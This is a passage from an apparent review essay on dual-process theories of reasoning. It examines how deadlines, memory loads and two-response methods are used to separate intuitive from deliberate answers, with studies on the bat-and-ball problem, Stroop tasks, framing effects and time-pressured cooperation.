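A person can solve a base-rate problem by picking the larger number, and some syllogisms by matching their wording. The bat-and-ball problem has no shortcut as obvious, because the correct price, 5 cents, doesn't appear in the question and finding it seems to take some calculation. It is also harder than the other two questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Drossbucket cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of participants solved it, compared with 40% and 48% for the others. Correct answers to this problem should therefore be especially likely to need deliberation.

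*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that used the two-response method, with both time pressure and a memory load for the first answer. In the multiple-choice version, a sentence such as "A pencil and an eraser cost $1.10 in total" stayed on the screen alone for 2 seconds. Then the second sentence, the question and four prices appeared, and people had 5 seconds to click on a price. The options were 5 cents (the correct answer), 10 cents (the tempting one), 15 cents (the sum of the two) and 1 cent. The no-conflict version left out the words "more than", so that the pencil cost $1 and the eraser 10 cents.

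Most people whose final answer was correct had also been correct at the first attempt. Bago and De Neys concluded that people who solve the problem often use deliberation to confirm a correct intuition, not to replace a wrong one.

In a later experiment, 159 people solved bat-and-ball problems, base-rate problems and syllogisms under the same limits. Across the three tasks, an average of 35.2% of conflict trials were 11 (correct both times) and 9.2% were 01 (corrected after a wrong first answer), so 79% of correct final answers were correct from the start. People were most consistent on the bat-and-ball problems, where on average 95.5% of a person's first answers were alike in accuracy, whether right or wrong. This is partly because some people consistently gave the heuristic answer, but it also means that few people got the price right on some problems and wrong on others, which suggests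 that those who solved the problem had a method.

People may not have found the correct answer intuitively. With the options on the screen, they can try 5 cents for the ball, add a dollar to get $1.05 for the bat, and check that the two prices make $1.10. They can also subtract the dollar from $1.10 and halve the remaining 10 cents. Either method might take a practised person less than 5 seconds, although holding a dot pattern in mind should make both harder. Asking people to type the price would prevent them from testing the options but not from halving.

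Some people may also remember the answer. At the end of the later experiment, researchers asked participants whether they knew the original problem, and dropped the bat-and-ball trials of 32 people who knew it and could solve it. This removes people who remember "5 cents", but not people who met a similar puzzle at school and remember how it works.

### How people check a first answer

In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem with more than 73,000 participants. According to Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, they accept that some people answer correctly without reflection but are not convinced that most correct answers arise this way.

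Their own studies mostly examined why people who say "10 cents" don't correct themselves. The numbers below come from *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog summary of the article.

| What Meyer and Frederick changed | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Warned people that many get the problem wrong | 13% rose to 23% with the simplest warning; across all warnings, changes ran from −9 to +17 points |
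| Told people that 10 cents is not the answer | Rose by 16 to 23 points |
| Asked people to consider the correct answer | More than doubled, to 31% |
| Asked people to enter the correct answer | 77% did so |
| Made the price difference smaller | 14% rose to 57% |

In the article that introduced the test, Frederick wrote that catching the error "is tantamount to solving the problem", a remark quoted in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*. But when he and Meyer told people that 10 cents was wrong, many still failed to find the right price. Meyer and Frederick therefore divide the people who answer "10 cents" into the "careless", who find the right price once they know they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who don't. In a two-response experiment, both groups would usually be coded 00.

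Meyer and Frederick's explanation is that people check their answers only approximately. A 10-cent ball and a $1 bat add up to exactly $1.10 and differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the bat cost only 50 cents more than the ball, subtracting 50 cents from $1.10 would give a 60-cent ball and a 50-cent bat. The bat would then be cheaper than the ball, which even a careless check should catch. In their studies, people slowed down and did much better as the stated price difference shrank.

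This is a different reason for the rarity of 01 answers. Two-response researchers usually emphasise that people who end up correct had a good intuition to begin with. But corrections will also be rare if people do use the extra time to check, and the check passes a wrong answer. The two explanations are compatible, and the share of correct final answers that were correct at once depends on both. Suppose that a hint added 16 to 22 points of corrections in the experiment with 159 people. The share would drop from 79% to between 53% and 58%, although nobody's intuitions had changed. (The 79% covers three tasks, so this is only a rough illustration.)

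Meyer and Frederick also question whether "10 cents" is a good example of a Type 1 answer. Byrd reports that most people seem to get it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that they are often aware of doing so. This complicates the use of a deadline on this problem, because if 5 seconds is long enough for a conscious subtraction, it may also be long enough for some people to halve the result.

### Colours and arrows

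Psychologists have traditionally thought that some much simpler tasks also require deliberate control. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Educated adults read words automatically, so the usual assumption is that they must hold back "red" before they can answer "blue". In the flanker task, people see five arrows in a row and have to report the direction of the middle one, which may point the opposite way from the others.

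In 2023 researchers ran both tasks with the two-response method. Participants had to remember six digits while giving their first answer, and the deadline was about the average time other people took on no-conflict trials without a deadline. The table shows the results for conflict trials.

| | Stroop | Flanker |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 44 | 49 |
| Deadline | 750 ms | 420 ms |
| First answers correct | 67.3% | 66.5% |
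| Correct by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Final answers correct | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| 11 | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| 01 | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| Share of correct final answers that were correct at once | 71% | 69% |

The researchers had to drop more than 40% of trials because people missed the deadline or failed the memory test. They then repeated the analysis with those trials included, counting every late first answer as wrong. The share of correct final answers that followed a correct first answer fell to 47% in the Stroop task and 43% in the flanker task. Even under this harsh assumption, the share was far above the near-zero level that a strict corrective account requires.

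Guessing also accounts for some of the correct first answers, at least in the arrow task. People got 16.8% of their first answers wrong on the no-conflict flanker trials. By the same estimate as for the reasoning problems, about 17 of the 66.5 percentage points of correct first answers on conflict trials were lucky guesses. Without those guesses, roughly half of the correct final answers would have been correct on the first response.

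The main difference from the reasoning tasks is how often people used extra time to correct a wrong first answer. They corrected about 83% of these answers in the Stroop task and 85% in the flanker task, compared with 15% for base-rate problems and 11% for syllogisms in Bago and De Neys's 2017 experiments. Everyone in the Stroop task knows the rule and can see at a glance that an answer was wrong, whereas people solving reasoning problems often don't know the rule, or know it but see no reason to use it.

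The fast correct answers are harder to interpret. Participants had been told to report the ink colour and had practised for dozens of trials, so they had set up the right response in advance, which Cho and colleagues would call proactive control. An answer given after 580 milliseconds, the average for conflict trials, may still depend on a deliberate intention the person formed minutes before.

The researchers also gave the Stroop task to the 159 people who did the reasoning problems, to see whether the same people do well on both. The tendency to be right at once correlated only weakly between the tasks (0.12), as did the tendency to correct oneself (0.18). The abilities that let a person name ink colours under pressure probably contribute little to fast correct answers in reasoning.

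### Where fast correct answers come from

The usual explanation is that practice makes logical rules automatic. Stanovich proposes this for "mindware", his term for the rules and strategies a person has learned. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tried to measure this with neutral problems, which need the same rules but suggest no heuristic answer. He gave 196 people neutral syllogisms and base-rate problems in the two-response format, with limits of 5 and 7 seconds and a dot pattern. He took a correct first answer to a neutral problem as a sign that the rule was automatic. He also gave them conflict problems without a time limit.

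People with more automatic knowledge did slightly better on the conflict problems. The correlation was 0.19 for syllogisms and 0.29 for base-rate problems, and automatic knowledge accounted for 6% and 8% of the differences in accuracy. When Burič added other measures, such as whether people could solve the neutral problems given enough time, automatic knowledge no longer predicted accuracy on either task.

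This is weak support for Stanovich's proposal, but the test was also somewhat indirect. On base-rate problems, knowing a rule automatically and knowing it at all correlated at 0.71, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression. The proposal also matters most for fast answers to conflict problems, but Burič's participants could take their time on those.

Individual differences in ability provide stronger evidence. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) found that cognitive capacity correlated 0.44 with giving a correct answer at once and 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. If able people did better mainly by overriding their intuitions, the second correlation should have been larger. Raoelison and colleagues conclude that able people do better mostly because their intuitions are better.

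There are two reasons for caution. Corrections are rare on these problems, so a person's tendency to correct is a noisy measure, and noise lowers correlations. Able people may also deliberate faster, or lose less of their working memory to the dots, and so finish some deliberation before the deadline.

An experiment published by Thompson and colleagues in 2018 helps with the second worry. They asked 224 people to judge base-rate problems sometimes by the statistics and sometimes by the stereotype, half of them under a strict deadline. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity were better at following the statistics than the stereotype, and people with low capacity showed the reverse. The deadline changed neither pattern. The statistics interfered when high-capacity people tried to judge by the stereotype, much as the word "red" interferes with naming blue ink. If these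 people were only faster at deliberating, they should have been good at ignoring the statistics when asked to.

Researchers can also try to create fast correct answers. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte and colleagues recruited 147 native French speakers and gave them base-rate, conjunction and bat-and-ball problems before and after an intervention. The trained group solved three problems of each type and read a short explanation after each one. For the bat-and-ball type, it gave the correct answer and the tempting one, and showed by simple addition why the tempting one fails. The control group solved the same problems without explanations. People had 3 seconds for the first answer to a base-rate problem, 5 for a conjunction problem and 8 for a bat-and-ball problem, with a dot pattern to remember each time. The results for conflict problems, averaged over the three tasks, were:

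| | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (70 people) | 37.8% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Control (77 people) | 32.8% | 39.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Before training, the trained group scored about 14 points higher when they had time to think. Afterwards the difference was about one point, because nearly everyone who could solve a problem now solved it at once. The gain from training was somewhat smaller on the base-rate problems, where people started from a higher level. An earlier study with English speakers used the same tasks and found a similar improvement in first answers (42 points, compared with 45 here).

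Of the 147 French participants, 95 had come across the bat-and-ball problem before and 92% had a university degree, which may explain why they began with fairly high scores. Excluding those 95 did not change the conclusions.

It is less clear what the trained people learned. They don't seem to have learned to distrust whatever answer came to mind, because they still got about 90% of the no-conflict problems right. They might have learned a surface rule, though. "Pick the larger group" works on both conflict and no-conflict base-rate problems, and "pick the single description" works on both kinds of conjunction problem, so the controls can't rule out either rule. The bat-and-ball controls are more useful. In the no-conflict version there are 100 adults, not 100 *more* adults than children, so someone who had learned only to halve the leftover amount would get it wrong. If many people had made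 that error, the average would have been well below 90%, so most must have noticed the difference in wording.

The change is surprisingly fast if logical intuitions need years of practice, because three explanations can't make a new rule automatic in that sense. More plausibly, people already knew how to add and compare, and learned from the explanations when to do it. Training may also have made deliberation quicker, especially as people had 8 seconds to subtract 100 from 140 and halve the result.

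Most people don't learn to solve the bat-and-ball problem through practice without an explanation. *Do we de-bias ourselves?* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) gave people 50 versions of the problem in a single session, and both their first and final answers stayed mostly wrong throughout. The few who did learn began giving correct first answers immediately. *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) used 100 problems and found that learning was equally likely to begin with a sudden correct hunch or with more careful deliberation. A fast correct answer late in a session may therefore result from deliberation on an earlier problem.

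### Following an answer as it forms

The two-response method records one answer at the deadline and another at the end. Other methods track the person's thinking between those two points or use no deadline.

Another way to find which answer came first is to track mouse movements. In 2016 Travers, Rolison and Feeney did this while people chose among answers to problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. People who chose the correct answer moved towards the heuristic one first, while those who chose the heuristic answer showed no pull towards the correct one. This is what the default-interventionist model predicts, and it appears to contradict the two-response results.

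The conflict is smaller than it looks. An average path bends towards "10 cents" even if only a quarter of the people who solve the problem start in that direction and the rest go straight to "5 cents". The correct reasoners in Bago and De Neys's experiments also seemed to feel some pull from the heuristic answer, since they were less confident on conflict problems. The lack of any pull towards "5 cents" among biased people is a more serious difference, because two-response researchers report that these people sense a conflict. But a person can doubt "10 cents" without having "5 cents" in mind, and that kind of doubt would lower confidence without drawing the cursor towards "5 cents".

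In 2017 Szaszi and colleagues found the opposite when they had people think aloud while solving the test. In 77% of cases with a correct final answer, the person started with that answer or with a line of thought that led to it. This is close to the 75% and 88% that Bago and De Neys found for base-rate problems and syllogisms. Szaszi and colleagues also found that 39% of people who answered incorrectly had reflected on their first response, which fits Meyer and Frederick's view that checking often fails.

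However, "a line of thought that led to it" includes people who set up the equation from the beginning, and who therefore deliberated without ever having to overcome "10 cents". Think-aloud results thus support the claim that most correct answers are not corrections, but provide little evidence about whether they are intuitions. The method may also miss a heuristic answer that a person thought of and dismissed without mentioning.

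A stricter classification gives lower and more varied numbers. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a think-aloud study of a verbal version of the test, defines thinking as reflective when a person is aware of the reasoning and deliberately holds back a first impulse. In one of the problems, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. The answer is second, though many people want to say first. Byrd reports that in his group's think-aloud research, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers were unreflective, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem. This is surprising because that problem seems to require calculation, and he leaves open whether these people solved the equation or used some shortcut.

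Brain recordings can detect responses that occur before a person can click or speak. Bago, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and slow thinking*, recorded electrical activity on the scalp during base-rate problems. Conflict problems produced a larger N2, a negative wave that usually appears 200 to 350 milliseconds after a stimulus, and a larger P3, a positive wave that follows it. Bago and colleagues take this as evidence that people process the base rates quickly and without deliberation.

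This agrees with the lower confidence people report on conflict problems, and it avoids the objection that they noticed the conflict only while typing a rating. But an early wave indicates only that something about the problem was unexpected. A large number next to the wrong group might be enough to produce one, and Ferreira and colleagues found signs of conflict even when the number was irrelevant. The wave also does not indicate which answer the person was leaning towards.

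The most direct way to do without a single deadline is to use many. In the response-signal method, which psychologists have long used to study memory, a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment after the problem appears, and the person must answer within a fraction of a second. Over many trials, the experimenter can plot accuracy against time. In the syllogism task, let *L*(*t*) be the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments when the signal comes at time *t*. Researchers typically fit a curve of the form

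*L*(*t*) = λ(1 − e^(−β(*t* − δ))) for *t* > δ, and 0 before that.

Here δ is the moment at which logic starts to influence answers, β is how fast its influence grows, and λ is the level it finally reaches. Results from a single deadline can't separate the three. In an invented example, logic starts to matter after 1.5 seconds in two groups. In the first group, λ is 40 points and β is 0.5 per second. In the second, λ is 25 points and β is 1.2 per second. At 3 seconds the gap would be 21 points in both groups. At 6 seconds it would be 36 points in the first and 25 in the second, where thinking longer would add almost nothing.

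Bago and De Neys's syllogism results look more like the second group, since accuracy on conflict problems rose by only 2 points after the deadline. But two measurements are too few to show how accuracy changes over time, and the small rise could also mean that people didn't use the extra time.

The method would be most useful for comparing logic with belief. If the default-interventionist model is right, belief should begin to influence answers clearly earlier than logic, and in between people should follow belief alone. If both are intuitive, they should begin to influence answers at about the same time. Researchers would not have to decide how many seconds count as intuitive, because they would be comparing when the two influences begin on the same problems.

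This design is demanding for reasoning research. Each person would have to answer many problems at every signal time, and some would work out the trick along the way, as a few of Raoelison and De Neys's participants did. Readers differ in speed, so early signals would catch slow readers in the middle of a sentence. A late effect of logic also would not show that deliberation produced it, because a slow intuition and a fast deliberation could produce the same curve. Partly for this reason, Purcell (2025) turned to computational models in which evidence for the logical answer and for the mistaken one builds up until one of them reaches a boundary.

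## What time pressure changes besides deliberation

Using hurried answers to measure intuition assumes that time pressure removes deliberation and changes nothing else. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption most closely outside the reasoning tasks, in choices between gambles and games about sharing money. They have found that deadlines also affect what people look at, whose answers are included in the analysis, and how many people make clear mistakes.

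### Looking at less, and at other things

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, tested whether a deadline strengthens the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. The 195 students started each trial with imaginary money, for example $78, and chose between a sure option and a gamble worth the same on average. The gamble gave them a 26% chance of keeping all the money and a 74% chance of losing it all. The sure option read either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", both of which left them with $20. The students had unlimited time to choose in one block of trials and one second in another.

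In *Time to Pay Attention?*, Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who played for points worth real money, and tracked their eye movements. The table gives the share of trials on which people chose the gamble.

| Experiment | Time limit | Sure option worded as a gain | Sure option worded as a loss | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
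| Guo and colleagues | 1 second | 31% | 65% | 34 points |
| Roberts and colleagues | None | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
| Roberts and colleagues | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 points |

Guo and colleagues took the larger effect as support for the dual-process view, in which a fast system produces the framing effect and a slower one corrects it when there is time. But they had told students to "respond quickly" in the timed block and, in most versions, to "maximize your money" in the other, so the goal changed along with the time limit. The framing effect still grew when 13 students played for real money with the same goal throughout, from 13 points without a limit to 18 with a limit of 1.25 seconds. It also grew from 4 points to 14 when 52 students had 1 second instead of 3.

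The eye-tracking data suggested another explanation. With the time limit, students chose after looking at only one of the two options on 54.4% of trials, compared with 11.7% without it. They rarely chose an option they had not looked at. The limit also affected where they looked first. The options were pie charts with one shade of grey for keeping and another for losing, so students could recognise a sure gain in their peripheral vision. Without the limit, 58% of first looks went to the sure option when it was a gain and 42% when it was a loss. With the limit, the figures were 68% and 40%.

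By a rough calculation, this could account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points by which the framing effect grew. Under the limit, the wording shifted first looks by 28 points. If the first look settled the choice on 54% of trials, that alone would produce a framing effect of about 15 points. The same calculation without the limit gives about 2 points (12% of 16). The true contribution is probably smaller, because hurried students who looked at both options tended to choose the one they saw second.

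On this account, a student who took "Keep $20" after one glance had no intuition that the sure gain beat the gamble, because they hadn't looked at the gamble. A dual-process theorist could reply that taking the first acceptable option is itself an intuitive choice. Roberts and colleagues accept that the two accounts may be compatible. They also suggest that working memory may help people adopt the strategy of looking at rewarding options first, in which case the deadline would have increased the influence of Type 2 processing. Their evidence is limited because nobody controlled where the students looked, so some may have looked first at the option they already preferred.

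Time pressure has not always made framing effects larger. In 1993, Svenson and Benson found that a 40-second limit made them smaller, and a 4-second limit made no difference in a 40-person pre-test for *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*. Guo and colleagues point out that people with 40 seconds may use quite different strategies from people with one second. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the display also matters, since time pressure has tended to increase the effect with pictures and reduce it with text.

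Under time pressure, people also gather less information when they have to search for it. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, participants could draw samples before deciding, and they drew an average of 8.6 under high time pressure and 12.9 under low.

People reading a syllogism under time pressure can skip a premise. Bago and De Neys reduced this risk by presenting their problems in stages, but this also gave participants time to think.

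### The people who miss the deadline

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) used time limits to test whether people cooperate intuitively. In their game, four players each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so a player gets back 50 cents of each dollar contributed. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing. Rand and his colleagues predicted that people would bring a habit of cooperating from daily life, where it usually benefits them, and that deliberation would show them it loses them money in this game.

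Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the student experiment, people who answered in time gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money than people who waited as told. But this comparison excludes about half of the time-pressure group, who answered too late.

Excluding people who miss the deadline can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that time pressure does nothing, and that half of all people are quick and give 70% of their money while the other half are slow and give 50%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so each gives 60% on average. If the experimenter then drops the slow people from the time-pressure group, the groups are no longer alike, and that group's average rises to 70%. Almost anyone can wait 10 seconds, so few people are dropped from the other group, its average stays near 60%, and a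 10-point difference appears.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017, *Registered Replication Report*) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Only 34.1% of people under time pressure answered within 10 seconds, while 92.5% of those told to wait did so. Among people who followed the timing instructions, those under time pressure gave 10.4 points more. When everyone was included, those under time pressure gave 0.4 points less (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9). In the original student data, the difference with everyone included was 8.6 points (−1.8 to 19.0).

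Pooling the figures for each laboratory shows where the 10 points came from. The table gives the average share of their money that people contributed.

| Instruction | Everyone | Answered within 10 seconds | Took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within 10 seconds | 60.8% (1,804 people) | 69.5% (618) | 56.3% (1,186) |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 61.6% (1,792 people) | 71.8% (134) | 60.8% (1,658) |

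Fast people gave about 70% whether or not anyone had hurried them, and slow people gave less, much as in the invented example. The original analysis compares the 69.5% with the 60.8%. (That gap is a little under 9 points, because the published figure averages over laboratories instead of people.)

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, replied that including everyone dilutes a real effect, since two-thirds of the time-pressure group did not do what the experiment required. If the instruction had no effect on those people, a true effect of up to 5.45 points would still fit the data (the top of the interval, 1.86, divided by 0.341, the share who complied). This is correct, but an effect of 10.4 points still does not fit the data. In a third of the group, it would show up as about 3.5 points in the whole group, well outside the interval.

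The larger figure could be real only if the deadline made people who answered late less generous, which Rand suggests may have happened. At his suggestion, the replication added a visible timer that counted down to zero, but participants could still answer after it ran out. Those who did may have felt annoyed or confused, or concluded that their choice no longer counted.

Rand also looked for signs of selection. People who met the deadline were more often men and had spent less time reading the instructions, but neither trait was associated with giving more. After he controlled for all the measured traits, the effect was 11.8 points. In laboratories with a larger effect among all participants, the exclusions also tended to increase the effect more, which he argues is what a real effect would produce. He designed these checks after seeing the results, and they can't rule out unmeasured differences.

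Meta-analyses also suggest that time pressure has a small effect on cooperation at most. Bouwmeester and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand in which time pressure raised cooperation by 1.3 points with everyone included and 4.3 points with exclusions. Another meta-analysis covered several ways of encouraging intuition. Its overall effect on cooperation came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion, and there was no clear effect without them. However, *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports more cooperation under pressure in a time-pressure experiment redesigned to avoid late answers and check people's understanding.

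The problem is milder in reasoning research. Bago and De Neys dropped 12% of trials in their deadline experiment, rather than 66%. Dropping a trial removed both of its answers, so they still compared first and final answers within the same people. The exclusions do affect whom the results describe, as well as comparisons between experiments with and without a deadline.

### Studying the task in advance

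Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, explains that participants in timed games can deliberate for as long as they like on the instruction screen. Experimenters apply the time limit only to the next screen, where people decide, because people might not understand the game if the limit also covered the instructions. Capraro also doubts that an answer after 5 or 10 seconds is intuitive, even without deliberation beforehand.

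The worry is serious for the contribution game because the instructions contain the whole problem, including the fact that a player loses money by contributing. By the time the clock starts, a participant only has to move a slider. But most people who met the deadline in the replication probably didn't do so by deciding in advance, since they had spent less time on the instructions.

*Rethinking spontaneous giving* applied the time limit to a single screen that held both the instructions and the choice. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Time pressure reduced cooperation, the opposite of what Rand and his colleagues had found. Truly fast choices may be selfish, or people with little time to read the rules may not have understood what cooperating would achieve.

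A compromise is to explain the task in advance but withhold one fact. Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, told 1,013 people that they would belong to Group 1 or Group 2 and would have to report which. A true report earned them and another participant 10 cents each, while a false one earned them 20 cents and the other participant 9 cents. They learned their group number only when the clock started. Among those told to answer within 5 seconds, 56.7% told the truth, compared with 44.2% of those told to think for at least 30 seconds.

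Capraro kept everyone in the analysis, so exclusions can't explain the difference. Random answering can't explain it either, because it would move the share of honest reports towards 50% but not beyond it. However, people under pressure took 10.3 seconds on average, twice the limit. They could also still decide to lie on the instruction screen, before they saw their group number, and then enter the other number.

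Bago and De Neys used the same method in their base-rate problems. It works better for reasoning problems than for moral choices, because participants cannot compare two groups before they know the groups' sizes.

Participants may have done some of their thinking weeks before the experiment. According to *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that supplies many research participants, said in 2013 that they had already played a median of 10 contribution games. Over the same period, the effect of time pressure on cooperation in that population shrank and then disappeared.

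### Deadlines compared with load, delay and instructions

A deadline can also cause errors unrelated to a tempting heuristic. To detect them, an experimenter needs questions that allow wrong answers other than the heuristic one. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Ozan Isler and Onurcan Yilmaz gave 3,667 people in 18 conditions the three Cognitive Reflection Test questions, the roses syllogism and the Linda problem. Each Cognitive Reflection Test question offered the correct answer, the heuristic answer and two other wrong answers, which were 1 and 9 pence for the bat-and-ball problem.

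The table shows the average number of answers of each kind that people gave in the main conditions, calculated from the published score distributions.

| Condition | Correct | Heuristic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 2.24 | 2.53 | 0.23 |
| 10-second limit | 1.64 | 2.95 | 0.41 |
| 5-second limit | 1.53 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Remembering four dots | 1.94 | 2.86 | 0.21 |
| Remembering five dots | 1.88 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
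| Told to rely on emotion | 1.44 | 3.26 | 0.30 |
| Told to rely on reason | 2.25 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| Had to wait 10 seconds | 2.22 | 2.53 | 0.25 |
| Had to wait 20 seconds | 2.28 | 2.48 | 0.24 |

The 10-second limit reduced the number of correct answers by an average of 0.60 per person. About 0.42 of these became heuristic answers, as the default-interventionist model predicts, and 0.18 became answers that were neither correct nor heuristic. So roughly three in ten of the lost correct answers became guesses, misreadings or half-finished sums. In an experiment with only two options, the experimenter would have counted many of these as heuristic answers.

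Remembering dots did not have this side effect. It lowered the number of correct answers by only about half as much, but heuristic answers replaced nearly all of the correct answers lost. This supports the earlier argument that load is the cleaner test of whether deliberation matters. The effect is small, though, and Isler and Yilmaz found it clearly only when they combined their two control groups.

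Neither delay improved performance, so people who have to wait 10 or 20 seconds apparently don't use the time to think harder than they otherwise would. So in the many experiments that compare time pressure with delay, including the cooperation experiments, a difference between the two groups probably reflects the effect of pressure. Longer delays may work better when a decision stirs up strong feelings. Isler and Yilmaz cite an experiment in which a 15-minute wait made people less likely to reject offers in a bargaining game, perhaps because their anger had faded.

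The most effective way to produce heuristic answers was to tell people to rely on emotion. However, people may then give the answer they think an emotional person would give, a problem Capraro raises for all methods that openly mention intuition or reason. People's reports can also differ greatly from what they do. Those told to rely on reason reported doing so much more than the control group did, but they gave no more correct answers.

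Only 30% of answers came within the strictest limit of 5 seconds, and 62.6% came within 10. An unenforced limit is in practice a strong instruction to hurry, and Isler and Yilmaz's results show that such an instruction works. It may work partly by leading people to answer on less evidence, which modellers call lower response caution.

### After the deadline has passed

A deadline can affect answers given after it is lifted. In Bago and De Neys's experiments it sped up even the untimed final answers, and in Isler and Yilmaz's it may also have made later answers less accurate. Isler and Yilmaz asked one group to justify each answer in writing, with no time limit, and this group averaged only 0.15 answers that were neither correct nor heuristic. Another group answered first under the 5-second limit, then had to wait 10 seconds and justify their final answer in writing. They averaged 0.36 such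 answers, more than people who had received no instructions. Hurry may not be the only cause of the extra errors, because the screen for the final answer also displayed the first one, and some people may have defended a mistaken first answer instead of correcting it.

If the first stage also makes people more attached to their first answer, two-response studies will underestimate how often people can correct themselves. Reassuringly, final answers in Isler and Yilmaz's standard two-response condition were about as accurate as those of the control group, which answered only once.

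### Which remedies repair which faults

Experimenters have a remedy for most of these faults, but nearly every remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping everyone in the analysis | Differences between the groups that exclusions create | Late answers dilute any real effect |
| Practice trials, or paying for speed | Late answers | Practice lets people work out a method in advance |
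| Short texts shown in stages | Answers from people who had no time to read | People can think between the stages |
| Holding back a key fact | Solving the problem early | People can still choose a rule in advance |
| Adding a memory load to the deadline | Quick deliberation, including during reading | More lost trials, and the side effects of hurry |
| Using a load without a deadline | Errors caused by hurry | People have time to deliberate between efforts to remember |

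Keeping everyone in the analysis, including those who answer late, is the right choice for the difference test, which compares a hurried group with an unhurried one. In most two-response studies, however, the program rejects late answers, so the researcher can only calculate how the results would change if every missing answer had been wrong. Keeping everyone does not suit the survival test, because an answer that took 20 seconds provides no evidence about intuition, and including it would count a deliberate answer as a fast one.

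Practice reduces the conflict between these two needs, because it leaves fewer late answers to keep or drop. Capraro reports that Everett and colleagues had people play a series of games before the main one, to get them used to answering quickly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani deducted money for every second that people spent on the decision screen. With either method, the experimenter can't tell how people became faster. Some may have learned to deliberate efficiently and others to look at only one part of the screen.

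Adding a memory load to the deadline is the best available defence of a survival test. If people still answer correctly while hurrying and remembering a dot pattern, quick deliberation is an unlikely explanation. But the combination does not prevent hurried reading or guessing, and it increases the share of lost trials, which rose to 17% when Bago and De Neys used both. For a difference test, load alone is usually better.

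None of these remedies prevents people from changing how they search for information. Short texts help because there is less to skip, but a person who expects to have 3 seconds can still decide to look only at the numbers. A researcher could use an eye tracker to check whether someone who chose "engineer" had looked at the description. Excluding participants who had not would bring back the selection problem, because they may differ in other ways from those who had.

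## Revised dual-process models and single-process rivals

Even if a deadline stopped people from deliberating and changed nothing else, psychologists would still disagree about what the answers mean. On Bago and De Neys's base-rate problems, people gave the correct answer both under the deadline and afterwards on about 30% of conflict trials (11), and the heuristic answer both times on about 57% (00). Some theorists explain such figures with a revised dual-process model, in which Type 1 processing produces the correct answer as well as the heuristic one. Others think there is only one process, which a deadline cuts short.

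### Two intuitions instead of one

The revised models are hybrid models. They keep the default-interventionist order but let one problem trigger several intuitions of different strength. Gordon Pennycook, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler published an influential version in 2015. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, describe its three stages, which would run like this on the boxer problem:

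1. The word "strong" brings "boxer" to mind, and the 995 engineers bring "engineer" to mind.
2. The person notices that the two answers conflict, or fails to notice.
3. If the person notices, Type 2 processing starts. The person may then override the stereotype, or may look for reasons to keep it.

On this model, people can be biased in two ways. Some say "boxer" because they never noticed a conflict, and others notice it but rationalize the stereotyped answer. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by De Neys and Tamara Glumicic in which people gave the stereotyped answer to 81% of the conflict problems and took about 5 seconds longer to give it than on no-conflict problems, so at least some of them had probably noticed the conflict.

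De Neys turned this idea into an argument against exclusivity, the assumption that one kind of answer can come only from Type 2 processing. The assumption concerns only problems on which intuition and deliberation are thought to disagree. De Neys also finds it in research on morality and cooperation. Many moral psychologists hold that people must deliberate before they will accept killing one person to save five. In research on cooperation, some psychologists think that generosity takes deliberation and others think that selfishness does, but both groups assume that only one of the choices is intuitive. In two-response studies of both topics, most people who ended with the supposedly deliberate choice had already made it in their first response.

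Dewey notes that a weaker form of exclusivity, in which people need Type 2 processing only to select the correct answer, might survive this evidence. De Neys replied that he claims only that Type 1 processing can produce the correct answer, not that it always will.

### How people know when to deliberate

De Neys accepts that no deadline can refute exclusivity (the threshold problem), so he also argues against it without relying on deadlines. People sometimes deliberate without anyone telling them to, so something must prompt them. De Neys asks what that could be if only Type 2 processing can produce "engineer".

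The traditional answer is that Type 2 processing monitors intuitions and steps in when it disagrees with one. But to disagree with "boxer", it must already have worked out "engineer". The person would have to deliberate in order to decide whether to deliberate. De Neys considers four ways out:

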